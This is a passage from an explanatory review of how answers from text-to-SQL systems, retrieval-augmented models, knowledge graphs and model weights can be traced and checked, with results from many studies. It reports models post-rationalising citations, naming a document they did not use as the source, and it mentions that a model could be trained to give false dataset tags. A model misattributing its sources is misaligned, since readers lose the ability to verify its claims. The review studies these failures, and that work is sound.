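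Comparing queries also can't reveal a mistake they all share. If the queries all join orders to shipments in the same wrong way, each will return 250 on any database with the same data.

### Defining business terms once

Many silent errors occur because a schema doesn't record what a business means by its terms. A semantic layer supplies those meanings. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes it as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables, with standard definitions of metrics and limits on which joins and filters a query may use. The layer might specify, for example, that "revenue" excludes cancelled orders.

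The simplest way to use a semantic layer is to put it in the model's prompt. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, a company that sells semantic-layer software, tested this on 100 questions about a retail database. Three models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly from the schema alone, and between 67.7% and 68.7% with a short document of definitions. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong with the document, and nothing forced the models to follow the definitions.

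Pillai's system, GROUND, checks each query against the semantic layer before running it. For example, a query for the number of repair orders must count distinct order numbers, because the table it uses has a row for every line of an order. If a query breaks a rule, GROUND sends the model a list of the violations and allows up to three revisions. Pillai reports no errors in the six categories measured, but scored the system with the same checks it uses, so any error the checks couldn't detect would not have been counted.

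Ai goes further and doesn't let the model write SQL. The model chooses from a list of approved concepts, metrics and routes between tables, and a conventional program compiles those choices into a query. The same choices always produce the same SQL. The program calculates each total at its own grain before joining it to other data, which would avoid the shipments error. It refuses to compile a query if it has no safe way to combine the tables.

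*Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) notes that averaging before a join can introduce errors when the query has several joins, because an average of averages isn't generally the overall average. Business software that uses this method therefore supports only one join.

### Counting refusals separately

Ai compared the compiler with a model that wrote SQL directly from the schema. Each system answered 38 questions about an insurance company three times, for a total of 114 runs:

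| Outcome | Model writes the SQL | Program compiles the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 113 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |
| Ran but gave a wrong answer | 29 | 0 |
| Probably correct on this data only | 7 | 0 |

The last row contains queries whose results were acceptable but whose structure suggested they would fail on other data. A language model made that judgement, and nobody confirmed it by running the queries on such data.

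The comparison favours the compiler, which had definitions that the direct system lacked and was the only one that could refuse to answer. Ai also developed the compiler while looking at these questions, and excluded six others after seeing the results. With those six restored, for a total of 44, the compiler was correct in all three runs for 38 questions and the direct system for 22. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from compilation, or how well the compiler would do on another company's database. Compilation also doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right meaning from the list.

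Reporting refusals separately matters because an accuracy score usually counts them as wrong answers. A system that answers 80 questions correctly and refuses 20 gets the same score as one that answers 80 correctly and gives wrong numbers for the other 20. Users of the first system know which 20 questions still need an answer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a study by dbt Labs, another semantic-layer vendor, in which failures with a semantic layer were usually refusals, while failures without one were usually confident wrong numbers. However, a system could avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question, so reports need to count correct answers as well as refusals and wrong answers.

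Sometimes the only right response is to refuse the question. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) removed a BIRD question about how many products a company had discontinued, because the database didn't record that. Any query written to answer it would have been a silent error, yet the benchmark required a query. GROUND lets a model refuse for a stated reason, such as an undefined metric or an ambiguous question. Pillai found that even the strongest model tested sometimes failed to recognise when it should refuse.

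Some systems use a compiler but also answer questions that it can't handle alone. In Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, a model takes table names and joins from compiled queries but writes the final SQL itself to handle more complicated questions. The compiler doesn't guarantee the parts that the model adds. The system matched the expected results on 94.15% of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 tasks, but Kim and colleagues warn that people who refine a semantic layer while looking at benchmark questions may end up writing the answers into its descriptions.

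A semantic layer can also improve the record of how an answer was produced. GROUND returns the SQL with the definitions and filters it used, so a reader can see which meaning of "revenue" produced a number, which the rows alone don't show. But if a definition is wrong, every answer that uses it will contain the same mistake and still pass the checks.

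## Are retrieved text and model weights harder to trace?

Even when a query gives a wrong answer, it leaves a record of what the system looked up. An answer written from retrieved text comes with citations, but they may not show where the model got its claims.

### When is a citation faithful?

In the earlier example about Berlin, a model could answer from its weights and then cite a document that seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Their full definition of a faithful citation has three conditions. If s is a statement in the answer, A is the set of retrieved documents and a is the cited document, the citation is faithful when:

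- a belongs to A
- a supports s
- a had a causal effect on s

If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the document should change either the statement or the evidence behind it, which is why Abbas and colleagues replaced dates in the passages. Adding irrelevant material, on the other hand, shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this as follows:

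1. A model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from one of the cited statements, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different document.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered document, they treat this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because a stray phrase isn't evidence for the statement.

The researchers used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, 12% cited the altered document when the researchers had chosen it at random. The share was 57% when the document was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

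### Adding a control

Those percentages don't show how often the model would have cited the same document without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured this and subtracted it:

attributable rate = P(model cites the document | phrase added) − P(model cites the document | no phrase added)

The control makes a big difference for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. The researchers selected these documents because the model cited them somewhere in its answer without the phrase, so all of them count as cited in the control. A high citation rate for them therefore means little unless the count includes only citations for the statement being tested.

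Khan and Bhuyan based their main result on retrieved documents that the first answer hadn't cited. The control rate for these documents is essentially zero because taking the phrase out restores the original prompt, and the model, which they ran without randomness, gives its original answer.

In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

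They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. This training rewards an agent mainly for a final answer that matches a reference answer. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered document:

| Dataset | Passages from | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
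| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the original model, about one in seven citations moved on NQ and HAGRID, one in 11 on QAMPARI, and one in 35 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has longer answers as well as different sources, so the reason for its lower rate is unclear.

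Reinforcement learning on correct answers produced no detectable improvement. Only one of the twelve differences from the original model was statistically significant, an increase of 3.0 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. It also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches. Still, there was little reason to expect an improvement, because the training didn't reward agents for citing the passage they had used.

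These rates measure how easily a citation moves, which isn't quite the same as how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A citation that doesn't move may still point to a document the model didn't use. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading of the citations that moved, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the" after the change.

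Abbas and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and found that 8.2% of its claims came from its weights. That figure describes where claims came from, while Khan and Bhuyan's describes which sources the model chose to cite. A model could take its answer from one retrieved passage and cite another, which would mislead a reader about the source.

### Can software detect an unfaithful citation?

Because support-checking software can't determine where a claim came from, some researchers look inside the model instead. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to find which parts affected whether it added a citation.

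Much of the model's decision to cite a document depended on matching names between the question and the document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model was more likely to cite a document that also contained "Uganda". The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than the researchers expected. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't establish how much the two processes overlap.

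Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting claims that came from the model's weights rather than the retrieved passages. The best methods measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the exact value in question, such as a date. Given one claim from each source, they correctly gave the claim from the weights a higher score about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

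Even these methods mostly detect whether the model could already produce a fact without the passages. The Qwen model could do this for 220 of the claims, but when it had the passages, only 13.2% of those claims came from its weights. For the other 205 claims, the share was 2.9%. The model is more likely to answer from its weights when it can produce the fact without the passages, but it still usually uses the passages. When Abbas and colleagues used the scores to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags were false alarms on every model.

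Larger models in the Qwen family answered from their weights more often, with rates rising from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. In about a quarter of the cases tested, the largest model gave both the false value from the passage and the value from its weights, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful to a reader than an answer from the weights alone, but the smaller Qwen models almost never did it.

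### What a passage preserves

A passage can keep qualifications that a stored statement loses. Suppose the source for s3, the statement that Borea owns Riverside Plant, is this sentence from a newspaper: "Borea is understood to have agreed to buy most of Riverside Plant, subject to approval by the regulator." A program that extracts (Riverside Plant, owned by, Borea) leaves out the journalist's uncertainty, the need for regulatory approval and that Borea would own only part of the plant. A query could return the statement with perfect provenance, and only a reader who followed the reference back to the newspaper would see the problem.

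A graph can store some of these details if its designers provide for them. Lunyakin gives an example in which a manager's comment explains why a division overspent. The link between the comment and the overspending has its own record, with a confidence of 0.82, the name of the person who confirmed it and a label marking it as causal. But a reader can't learn what the doubt was about from a number like 0.82, as they could from a phrase like "subject to approval by the regulator".

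Context can also disappear when the original source is already a list. US companies attach lists of their subsidiaries to their annual reports, but the rules let them omit those that aren't significant. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) loaded more than 212,000 entries from such lists into a database and a graph. Nothing in an individual entry indicates that the list may be incomplete, so a user could wrongly conclude that a company missing from the results isn't a subsidiary.

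*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) uses the MINE-1 benchmark to test how well converting text to a graph preserves facts. A judge sees only the part of the graph retrieved for a factual statement and decides whether it supports the statement. This would detect a missing fact, but a graph could pass even if it omitted the source text's hedges about a fact.

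Another option is to use the graph only to find passages. *SHREK* (2026) describes a system that follows links between entities and records which passages each triple came from. The system then gives the model five of the original passages and none of the triples. The model and the reader both see the author's wording, but the model may still cite a passage it didn't use.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

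Weights are much harder to trace than retrieved text because, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), they don't link back to the training data. One public training dataset, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone who wants to trace an answer to its training data has to reconstruct the link afterwards or build it in during training.

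Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a model's entire training data for passages that match its answer word for word. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that also appear in the training data.
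2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is about 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match those of the question and answer.

The first step is fast because an index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the exact phrase isn't there, the closest match is next to where it would have been. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds.

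In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool showed training documents containing those words, often with the address of the original web page. A reader can start checking there, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, a citation for it, or evidence supporting it. The model may have learned the fact from other documents that worded it differently, which the tool wouldn't find. A matching document could also be wrong, or quote the claim to reject it.

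Training-data attribution tries to measure directly how much a training example contributed to an answer. One approach, influence functions, estimates this from the model's gradients, which describe how small changes to the weights would affect its output. The calculation requires too much computation for trillions of tokens. According to *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers have applied approximate versions to language models, but the results can become unstable when training has several stages with different goals.

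DebugLM instead trains the model to name the dataset behind its answer. Each dataset gets a tag, and the model learns from two versions of every example. One contains the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises a combined error:

L = L_standard + β · L_debug

L_standard is the error on the ordinary examples, L_debug is the error on the tagged ones, and β sets how much the tagged ones count. Afterwards, a developer can add the marker to any question, and the model will follow its answer with a tag.

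Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, using five datasets on subjects such as medicine and fictional authors. The models identified the right dataset for about 96% of new questions. A separate, much smaller model trained to identify the dataset scored about 98%. DebugLM remained accurate when the researchers made some questions multiple choice and asked for only a letter. Methods that compared the answer's wording with the training data did much worse, because a single letter has almost no wording to compare.

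The tag is still a prediction by the model, which could learn to associate medical questions with the medical dataset even if a particular answer came from elsewhere. Both models had also learned from enormous amounts of untagged text before the experiment, and DebugLM could still tag a medical fact from that text with the medical dataset. Even a correct tag identifies only a dataset, so a reader would have to search it to find a source for the claim.

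Few people can use these methods on the models they rely on. OLMoTrace would work on any model, but it requires all of the model's training data, which Hohensinner and colleagues note that the major developers keep secret. Developers can add DebugLM's tags only during training. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, which would be hard for an outsider to detect. Identifying the dataset that caused an error also doesn't correct the error in the model's weights.

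### Comparing weights, text and graphs on the same questions

Lunyakin's test on company filings, mentioned earlier, is one of the few direct comparisons of all three. It used 145 questions from the FinanceBench benchmark. The full results cover two kinds of keyword search and two graphs, one of which had an ontology (a formal description of the kinds of things and relations it contains).

| What the model received | Correct answers | Citation traceability | Evidence about the wrong company |
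|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 4.1% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Results of a standard keyword search | 11.7% | 0.463 | 16.8% |
| Results of a keyword search that favours financial terms | 11.7% | 0.418 | 20.2% |
| Results from a graph without an ontology | 10.3% | 0.488 | 0% |
| Results from a graph with an ontology | 11.0% | 0.515 | 0% |

The graph with an ontology scored 0.052 higher than standard keyword search on citation traceability, measured as the F1 overlap between cited and correct sources (95% interval 0.024 to 0.083). It did better on 23 questions, worse on 4 and the same on 118. The two differed in correctness on only one question.

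One example question was about Amazon's net income for 2019. Both systems answered correctly, but keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report just above the right page from Amazon's. The graph system recorded that it had started from Amazon, net income and 2019, so a reviewer could see why it chose each piece of evidence. Two of those pieces were about Amazon in 2017. The graph system excluded other companies but only gave a lower score to other years, and about a fifth of the evidence it selected for questions that named a period came from the wrong period.

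The graph system also depends heavily on keywords. It first uses the graph to decide which evidence is eligible, then ranks that evidence with this formula:

score = 0.45 · keyword match + 0.20 · graph path + 0.20 · concepts covered + 0.15 · period covered

Keyword matching has the largest weight, which may explain why the answers were so similar. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a graph to keyword search more than that of replacing keyword search with a graph.

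Low accuracy is another limitation. The automatic scorer was strict, but a second language model that reviewed 30 answers from each system accepted only 30% from the graph with an ontology and 23% from standard keyword search. No person checked those judgements. By either measure, most citations accompanied answers marked wrong. The graph system had a complete path from company to filing to page for every piece of evidence it selected, yet its traceability score was only 0.515. Complete records didn't ensure that the system found the right evidence or that the model cited it. Lunyakin, the study's only author, also developed the graph system, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison independently.

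Amin's study of 167,050 US company filings compared several systems. One had a model write SQL. Another searched only the risk section of each annual report for passages similar in meaning to the question. In the graph system, a model wrote a query to identify the relevant companies, and software then fetched passages from their filings for the model to read. Each system attempted 20 questions three times. To pass, an answer generally had to name the right companies and cite a correct filing.

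| Type of question | Graph | SQL | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one company disclosed about a risk | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Counts and rankings across all companies | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Risks and subsidiaries of companies linked to a named person | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Whether a subsidiary also files its own reports | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

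The SQL system gave 10 answers that were acceptable except that they lacked a correct citation, similarity search gave 12, and the graph system gave none. Amin attributes this to the graph storing a filing number with every link, so the model had the numbers before it read any text. But an answer could count as otherwise acceptable just by naming the right companies and including one expected keyword, so some of those 22 answers may have had other faults too.

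All six confident falsehoods came from the SQL system, even though it answered from executed queries. In one, its answer about Monica Lozano included companies connected to Mariano and Santiago Lozano, because its query matched people by surname. The graph system avoided this error because it matched people by their official identifiers. A better description of the database made the SQL system more capable but also less safe, because it began answering questions about people that it had previously refused to answer.

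Amin built the graph and wrote the questions, and each row of the table is based on only five questions. The results also depend on the model. When Amin used the same graph system with two other models and asked one of the questions about people, one model gave an incomplete answer and the other refused.

Similarity search did badly even on questions about a single document. For a question about supply-chain risks at Moderna, a drug company, it retrieved passages about such risks at NVIDIA and other companies. Amin expects filtering passages by company identifier would largely fix this, and Lunyakin plans to test keyword search with such a filter. Neither study has yet shown how much of the graph's advantage would remain if text search used the same identifiers.

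## Do people notice errors when shown a query, a path or a citation?

A reader can check a query, a graph path or a citation, but will notice an error only by checking and recognising what is wrong. Researchers have most often used SQL to test whether people notice errors.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, asked 20 people who knew SQL to each answer 12 questions from three databases. Ten wrote queries by hand. The other ten typed questions into a commercial product in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the SQL. This second group could read and edit each query before running it.

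The people with the model took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Part of it came from one session in which the product timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Excluding that participant raises the model group's accuracy to 50%. Because the model group worked faster, both groups produced correct answers at a similar rate, 4.6 an hour with the model and 4.2 without.

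Of the 65 wrong answers from people using the model, 34 were silent errors, as were 26 of the 43 from people who wrote their own SQL. Writing a query yourself therefore doesn't guarantee that you'll notice its mistakes. For one question, participants had to count authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the model submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, which also counted Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Participants' positive remarks as they worked didn't reliably predict whether their answers were right. Participants had more help than most users, because every question came with a hint about which columns to use.

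People still accept wrong queries when they have newer models. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to find and fix the mistakes in complicated queries. For most of the tasks, they could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. They finished 37 of 59 attempts, but 13 of the 37 finished queries were still wrong. Most participants checked their work by reading the query clause by clause and running it to see whether the output looked right. Only three compared individual rows with the requirements.

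GPT-5.4 alone could fix these queries with 90–100% accuracy, although results varied between tasks. When participants could use a model, they got 23 of their 32 finished queries right (72%). One possible reason for the gap is that they often told the model very little. In 33 of the 60 prompts about a piece of SQL, they included neither the task description nor any information about the tables. Without the task description, a model can't judge whether a query answers the question. Some participants withheld information on purpose because they wanted a hint rather than a solution.

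### Explaining a query step by step

People might find more errors if software explained the query to them. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared three such tools with a plain SQL editor. DIY breaks a query into steps and explains each in English, SQLVis draws the query as a diagram, and MISP asks the user about it in a chat. The 26 participants ranged from novices to experienced SQL users.

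| Tool | Faulty queries repaired | Participants who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain editor | 55% | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 13 |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 5 |
| Chat (MISP) | 53% | 1 |

The differences in repair rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.82). On easy queries, people were fastest with the plain editor. But every query in the study was faulty and the researchers scored only the repairs, so they didn't test whether people could tell a faulty query from a correct one. Most participants thought the step-by-step explanations helped them find errors, but half thought the explanations didn't help them fix errors. A tool could therefore have helped people notice mistakes without improving their repair rates.

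*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets users edit the step-by-step explanation of a SQL query. In one example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and one step of the explanation reads "Keep the records where month is January." The user can change this to "between January and March", add a step for the year, and have the system rewrite the SQL. Users can also click on a step to see its result, or point to a column name to highlight that column in the database.

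Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP. All three used the same model, whose first query was right about half the time. Participants accepted a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they considered finished with SQLucid, 33% with DIY and 44% with MISP. Confidence was also highest with SQLucid, at 6.4 out of 7.

A second study with eight people removed the highlighting and the intermediate results, and accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 81.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the written steps and the ability to edit them. Neither study included people who saw only the SQL, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped compared with the query alone. The scores also combine noticing an error with fixing it, since someone who suspects a mistake but can't correct it may submit the query anyway.

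A much smaller experiment separated judging a query from repairing it. In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023) asked four software engineers whether complicated queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. They saw some queries in SQL and others as numbered plans, in which each line performs one simple operation. The engineers were right 34% of the time with SQL and 67% with plans (p < 0.06).

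Nearly all of that improvement came from the correct queries. The engineers recognised 25% of these as correct when shown SQL and 79% when shown plans. They recognised 50% of the incorrect queries as incorrect with SQL and 53% with plans, so the plans hardly helped them catch errors.

### Checking a query in pieces

In DecoVal, a system described by Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, a person or a model checks a query one part at a time:

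1. Software splits the query into blocks, which are smaller queries that can use each other's results. It can reorder joins and move filters, but only in ways that provably leave the result unchanged. Putting the blocks back together therefore gives a query equivalent to the original, including any mistakes.
2. A language model writes a sub-question for each block except the last, which has to answer the user's original question. The model doesn't see the SQL of the block it is writing for, so it can't simply describe what that block does.
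3. A separate call to the model describes the data that each block passes to the next.
4. The checker decides whether each block answers its sub-question, assuming that its inputs match their descriptions.
5. DecoVal accepts the query only if the checker accepts every block. A rejected block shows where to look for the error.

Suppose a user wants the yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20% of the average quantity for that part. DecoVal splits the SQL query into four blocks, which find the relevant parts, calculate the threshold for a given part, select the orders below it and add up the revenue. If the query mistakenly used the average across all parts, the error would be easy to miss in the full SQL. It would be much easier to see in the second block, because the threshold should depend on the part but the block wouldn't take a part as input.

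Zhang and colleagues prove that if every block is correct and the sub-questions fit together, the whole query is correct. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will write suitable sub-questions.

DecoVal also has to decide how finely to split a query. It gives each possible split a score:

score = e^(−μn) · F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₙ

Here n is the number of different blocks, F₁ to Fₙ estimate how reliably the checker will judge each one, and μ is a small penalty for every extra judgement. A block's F falls when it exceeds the checker's limits for features such as joins or nested queries, or when its result has no clear meaning in relation to the question. With the default settings, if the limit were two joins, a block with four would score 0.5 for its joins. Splitting it into two blocks with two joins each would raise that part of the score to 1 · 1 = 1. The researchers chose the limits using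 earlier studies of SQL mistakes and their own judgement, so the scores aren't measured probabilities.

Twenty students who had taken a database course took part in a test of the system. Each student judged one whole query and one query in blocks, without help from a language model. A model had written the queries to try to answer two business questions.

| | Whole query | Query in blocks |
|---|---|---|
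| Faulty queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time for a faulty query | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median time for a correct query | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

In nine of the ten rejections with blocks, students identified either the faulty block or one that used its result. They found errors such as a query that kept only one of several tied rows and a division that dropped the decimals from an average. Students took longer to check faulty queries in blocks, probably because they had to judge every block even after finding a mistake, whereas with a whole query they could stop once they found one.

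This is the largest improvement in any of these SQL studies, but it is based on 22 judgements of four faulty queries. The students who saw blocks were also given sub-questions and descriptions, which the others lacked. Some of the improvement may have come from these additions, or from having to give a verdict on every part, rather than from splitting the queries.

### When a model does the checking

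Zhang and colleagues also had language models judge 305 queries, of which 243 had failed their benchmark's test and 62 had passed. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Faulty queries rejected (of 243) | Correct queries rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole query once | 61 | 6 |
| Judge the whole query once per block | 83 | 6 |
| Judge each block | 97 | 8 |
| Run the whole query on invented data | 188 | 33 |
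| Run each block on invented data | 220 | 46 |

In the second row, the model judged the whole query as many times as it had blocks, and one rejection was enough to reject it. This caught 22 more faulty queries than judging once. Splitting the query into blocks caught another 14, so more than half of DecoVal's advantage came from giving the model more chances to reject the query.

Even with blocks, the model missed 60% of the faulty queries. Jin and colleagues found that benchmark reference queries are often wrong, so some of these queries may have been correct. In the last two rows, the model made up a small database and gave the answer it expected, and the researchers compared that answer with the query's actual result. This caught far more errors, but with blocks it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct queries.

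Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of good blocks, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 19% of correct queries with four blocks and 34% of those with eight. In the experiments, with an average of about eight blocks per query, the three models tested caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the faulty queries than when judging whole queries, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct ones. For two of the models, changing the block size mostly reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with the default size, which averaged four blocks per query.

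Splitting a query into blocks can also hide an error in how two blocks combine. In one query, a join kept rows that had no match, and a later step turned each of them into an extra row of the result. Both blocks looked right on their own, and the model found the problem only when given the whole query. Checking whole queries as well as blocks, and rejecting a query if either check rejected it, raised the number of errors caught from 97 to 110, with at most two more false alarms.

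### Checking a path through a graph

A path may seem easier to check than SQL because a reader can follow it from one name to the next. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use such paths in a system called LinkQ. A model writes a SPARQL query, and LinkQ shows it with an explanation, a diagram of the query's path and a table describing each identifier.

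Fourteen people who had worked with both knowledge graphs and language models used LinkQ to explore Wikidata and a cybersecurity graph. The researchers warned them that LinkQ made mistakes, and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong. Some participants trusted wrong answers anyway, because LinkQ's diagram matched their idea of how to query the graph. One was certain before the query had run that the answer would be right. Others thought of reasons why a clearly wrong answer might be correct.

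Participants with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at a query before running it, and one participant would have preferred just an answer and a link to its source. To check answers, seven of the 14 participants followed links from the results to the underlying entries. Five asked further questions, for instance looking up the full cast of a film to confirm that a singer had appeared in it. Four accepted answers without checking, and one of them explained, "it says it is. So that must be the answer." Participants accepted answers unchecked more often with the cybersecurity graph, where they felt less able to judge the results.

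A query diagram shows which relations the query follows, but not whether the graph's facts are complete or what its values mean. When LinkQ reported how much films had earned, for example, it didn't indicate whether the figures were worldwide or regional. Everyone in the study saw the diagrams, so the study can't show how much they increased trust in wrong answers.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Graphionale*, but with diagrams of a model's argument instead of paths through a knowledge graph. Each node in a diagram is a step in the argument, and the links show which steps support or oppose others. They gave 204 people 15 puzzles each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a model's reasoning as either a diagram or text with the same content, and could then change their answer. For five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

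On logic puzzles written in words, people who saw the diagrams followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people who saw text. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the difference was 20 points. But on puzzles about visual patterns, the diagrams made people 19 points more likely to reject correct reasoning and 23 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

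Participants' preferences showed the opposite pattern. They were less satisfied with diagrams for the word puzzles and more satisfied with them for the visual ones. Users' praise for a display, like the praise LinkQ's users gave its diagrams, is therefore weak evidence that the display helps people find errors.

A path through a knowledge graph is more like a verbal argument than a visual pattern, so the result for word puzzles is mildly encouraging. But those puzzles contained everything people needed to check the reasoning, whereas a path doesn't show whether its statements are true.

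### Explanations and sources for text

Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a model's prose answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers. A likely reason is that an explanation is more text from the same model, while a source gives the reader something separate to compare with the answer. That benefit depends on the source being relevant and on the reader opening it.

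### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in what people had to do and in how many of the cases contained an error:

| Study | Participants | Task | Cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 20 SQL users | Answer questions with or without a model | Not fixed in advance |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 16 SQL users, half of them beginners | Repair queries, mostly with a model | All |
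| Ning and colleagues | 26 people of mixed experience | Repair queries | All |
| Tian and colleagues | 30 people, half new to SQL | Obtain a correct query | About half of first attempts |
| Eyal and colleagues | 4 software engineers | Accept or reject queries | Half |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 students | Accept or reject queries | 22 of 34 judgements |
| Li and colleagues | 14 graph practitioners | Explore graphs and assess answers | Some, chosen deliberately |
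| Wang and colleagues | 204 people online | Solve puzzles after seeing a model's reasoning | 5 of 15 |

In most of these experiments, errors were much more common than they would be in a system good enough for everyday use. People who rarely see a wrong answer may check less carefully, so they could miss a larger share of errors than these participants did.

None of these studies compared a query, a path and a passage on the same questions. LinkQ's users saw the query and the path together, and the SQL studies had no passages. A direct test could use the mistaken Riverside query, which looked up the plant's owner instead of its operator. One group would see the SPARQL, another the path from the plant through Borea to Norway, and a third a passage about Borea, its ownership of the plant and its Norwegian head office. Researchers could then count how many people in each group noticed that the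 evidence was about the wrong company.

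## What happens when a stored fact is wrong or out of date?

In July 2018, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, told people that the comic-book writer Stan Lee was dead. He died that November (Reints, 2018, *Stan Lee, Co-Creator of Marvel, Has Passed Away at 95*). Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) attributes the mistake to a Wikidata user who had added a false date of death to Lee's entry.

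A journalist's son asked Siri how old Stan Lee was, and Siri replied that he had died on 2 July. According to *Siri Was Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018), Siri was still giving this answer the next morning but later stopped. Someone removed the date from Wikidata, and the episode seems to have lasted less than a day.

Apple declined to comment, but its researchers later described how its software handles such questions. In the system that Ilyas, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2022), in *Saga*, present, "How old is Joe Biden" becomes a formal query for a person's age, which an engine runs on a graph built from Wikidata and many other sources. If Siri worked in a similar way in 2018, the error travelled like this:

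1. A user added a false date of death to Wikidata.
2. Apple's software copied it into the data that Siri used.
3. Someone asked for Lee's age, and the software produced a suitable query.
4. The engine found a date of death, so Siri announced a death instead of an age.

Only the first step was at fault, since the query suited the question and the answer followed from the stored data. The false statement was about Lee's death, which the boy hadn't asked about. Someone who checked only Lee's date of birth would have found nothing wrong, but a full derivation would have included the date of death.

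### How one error reaches many answers

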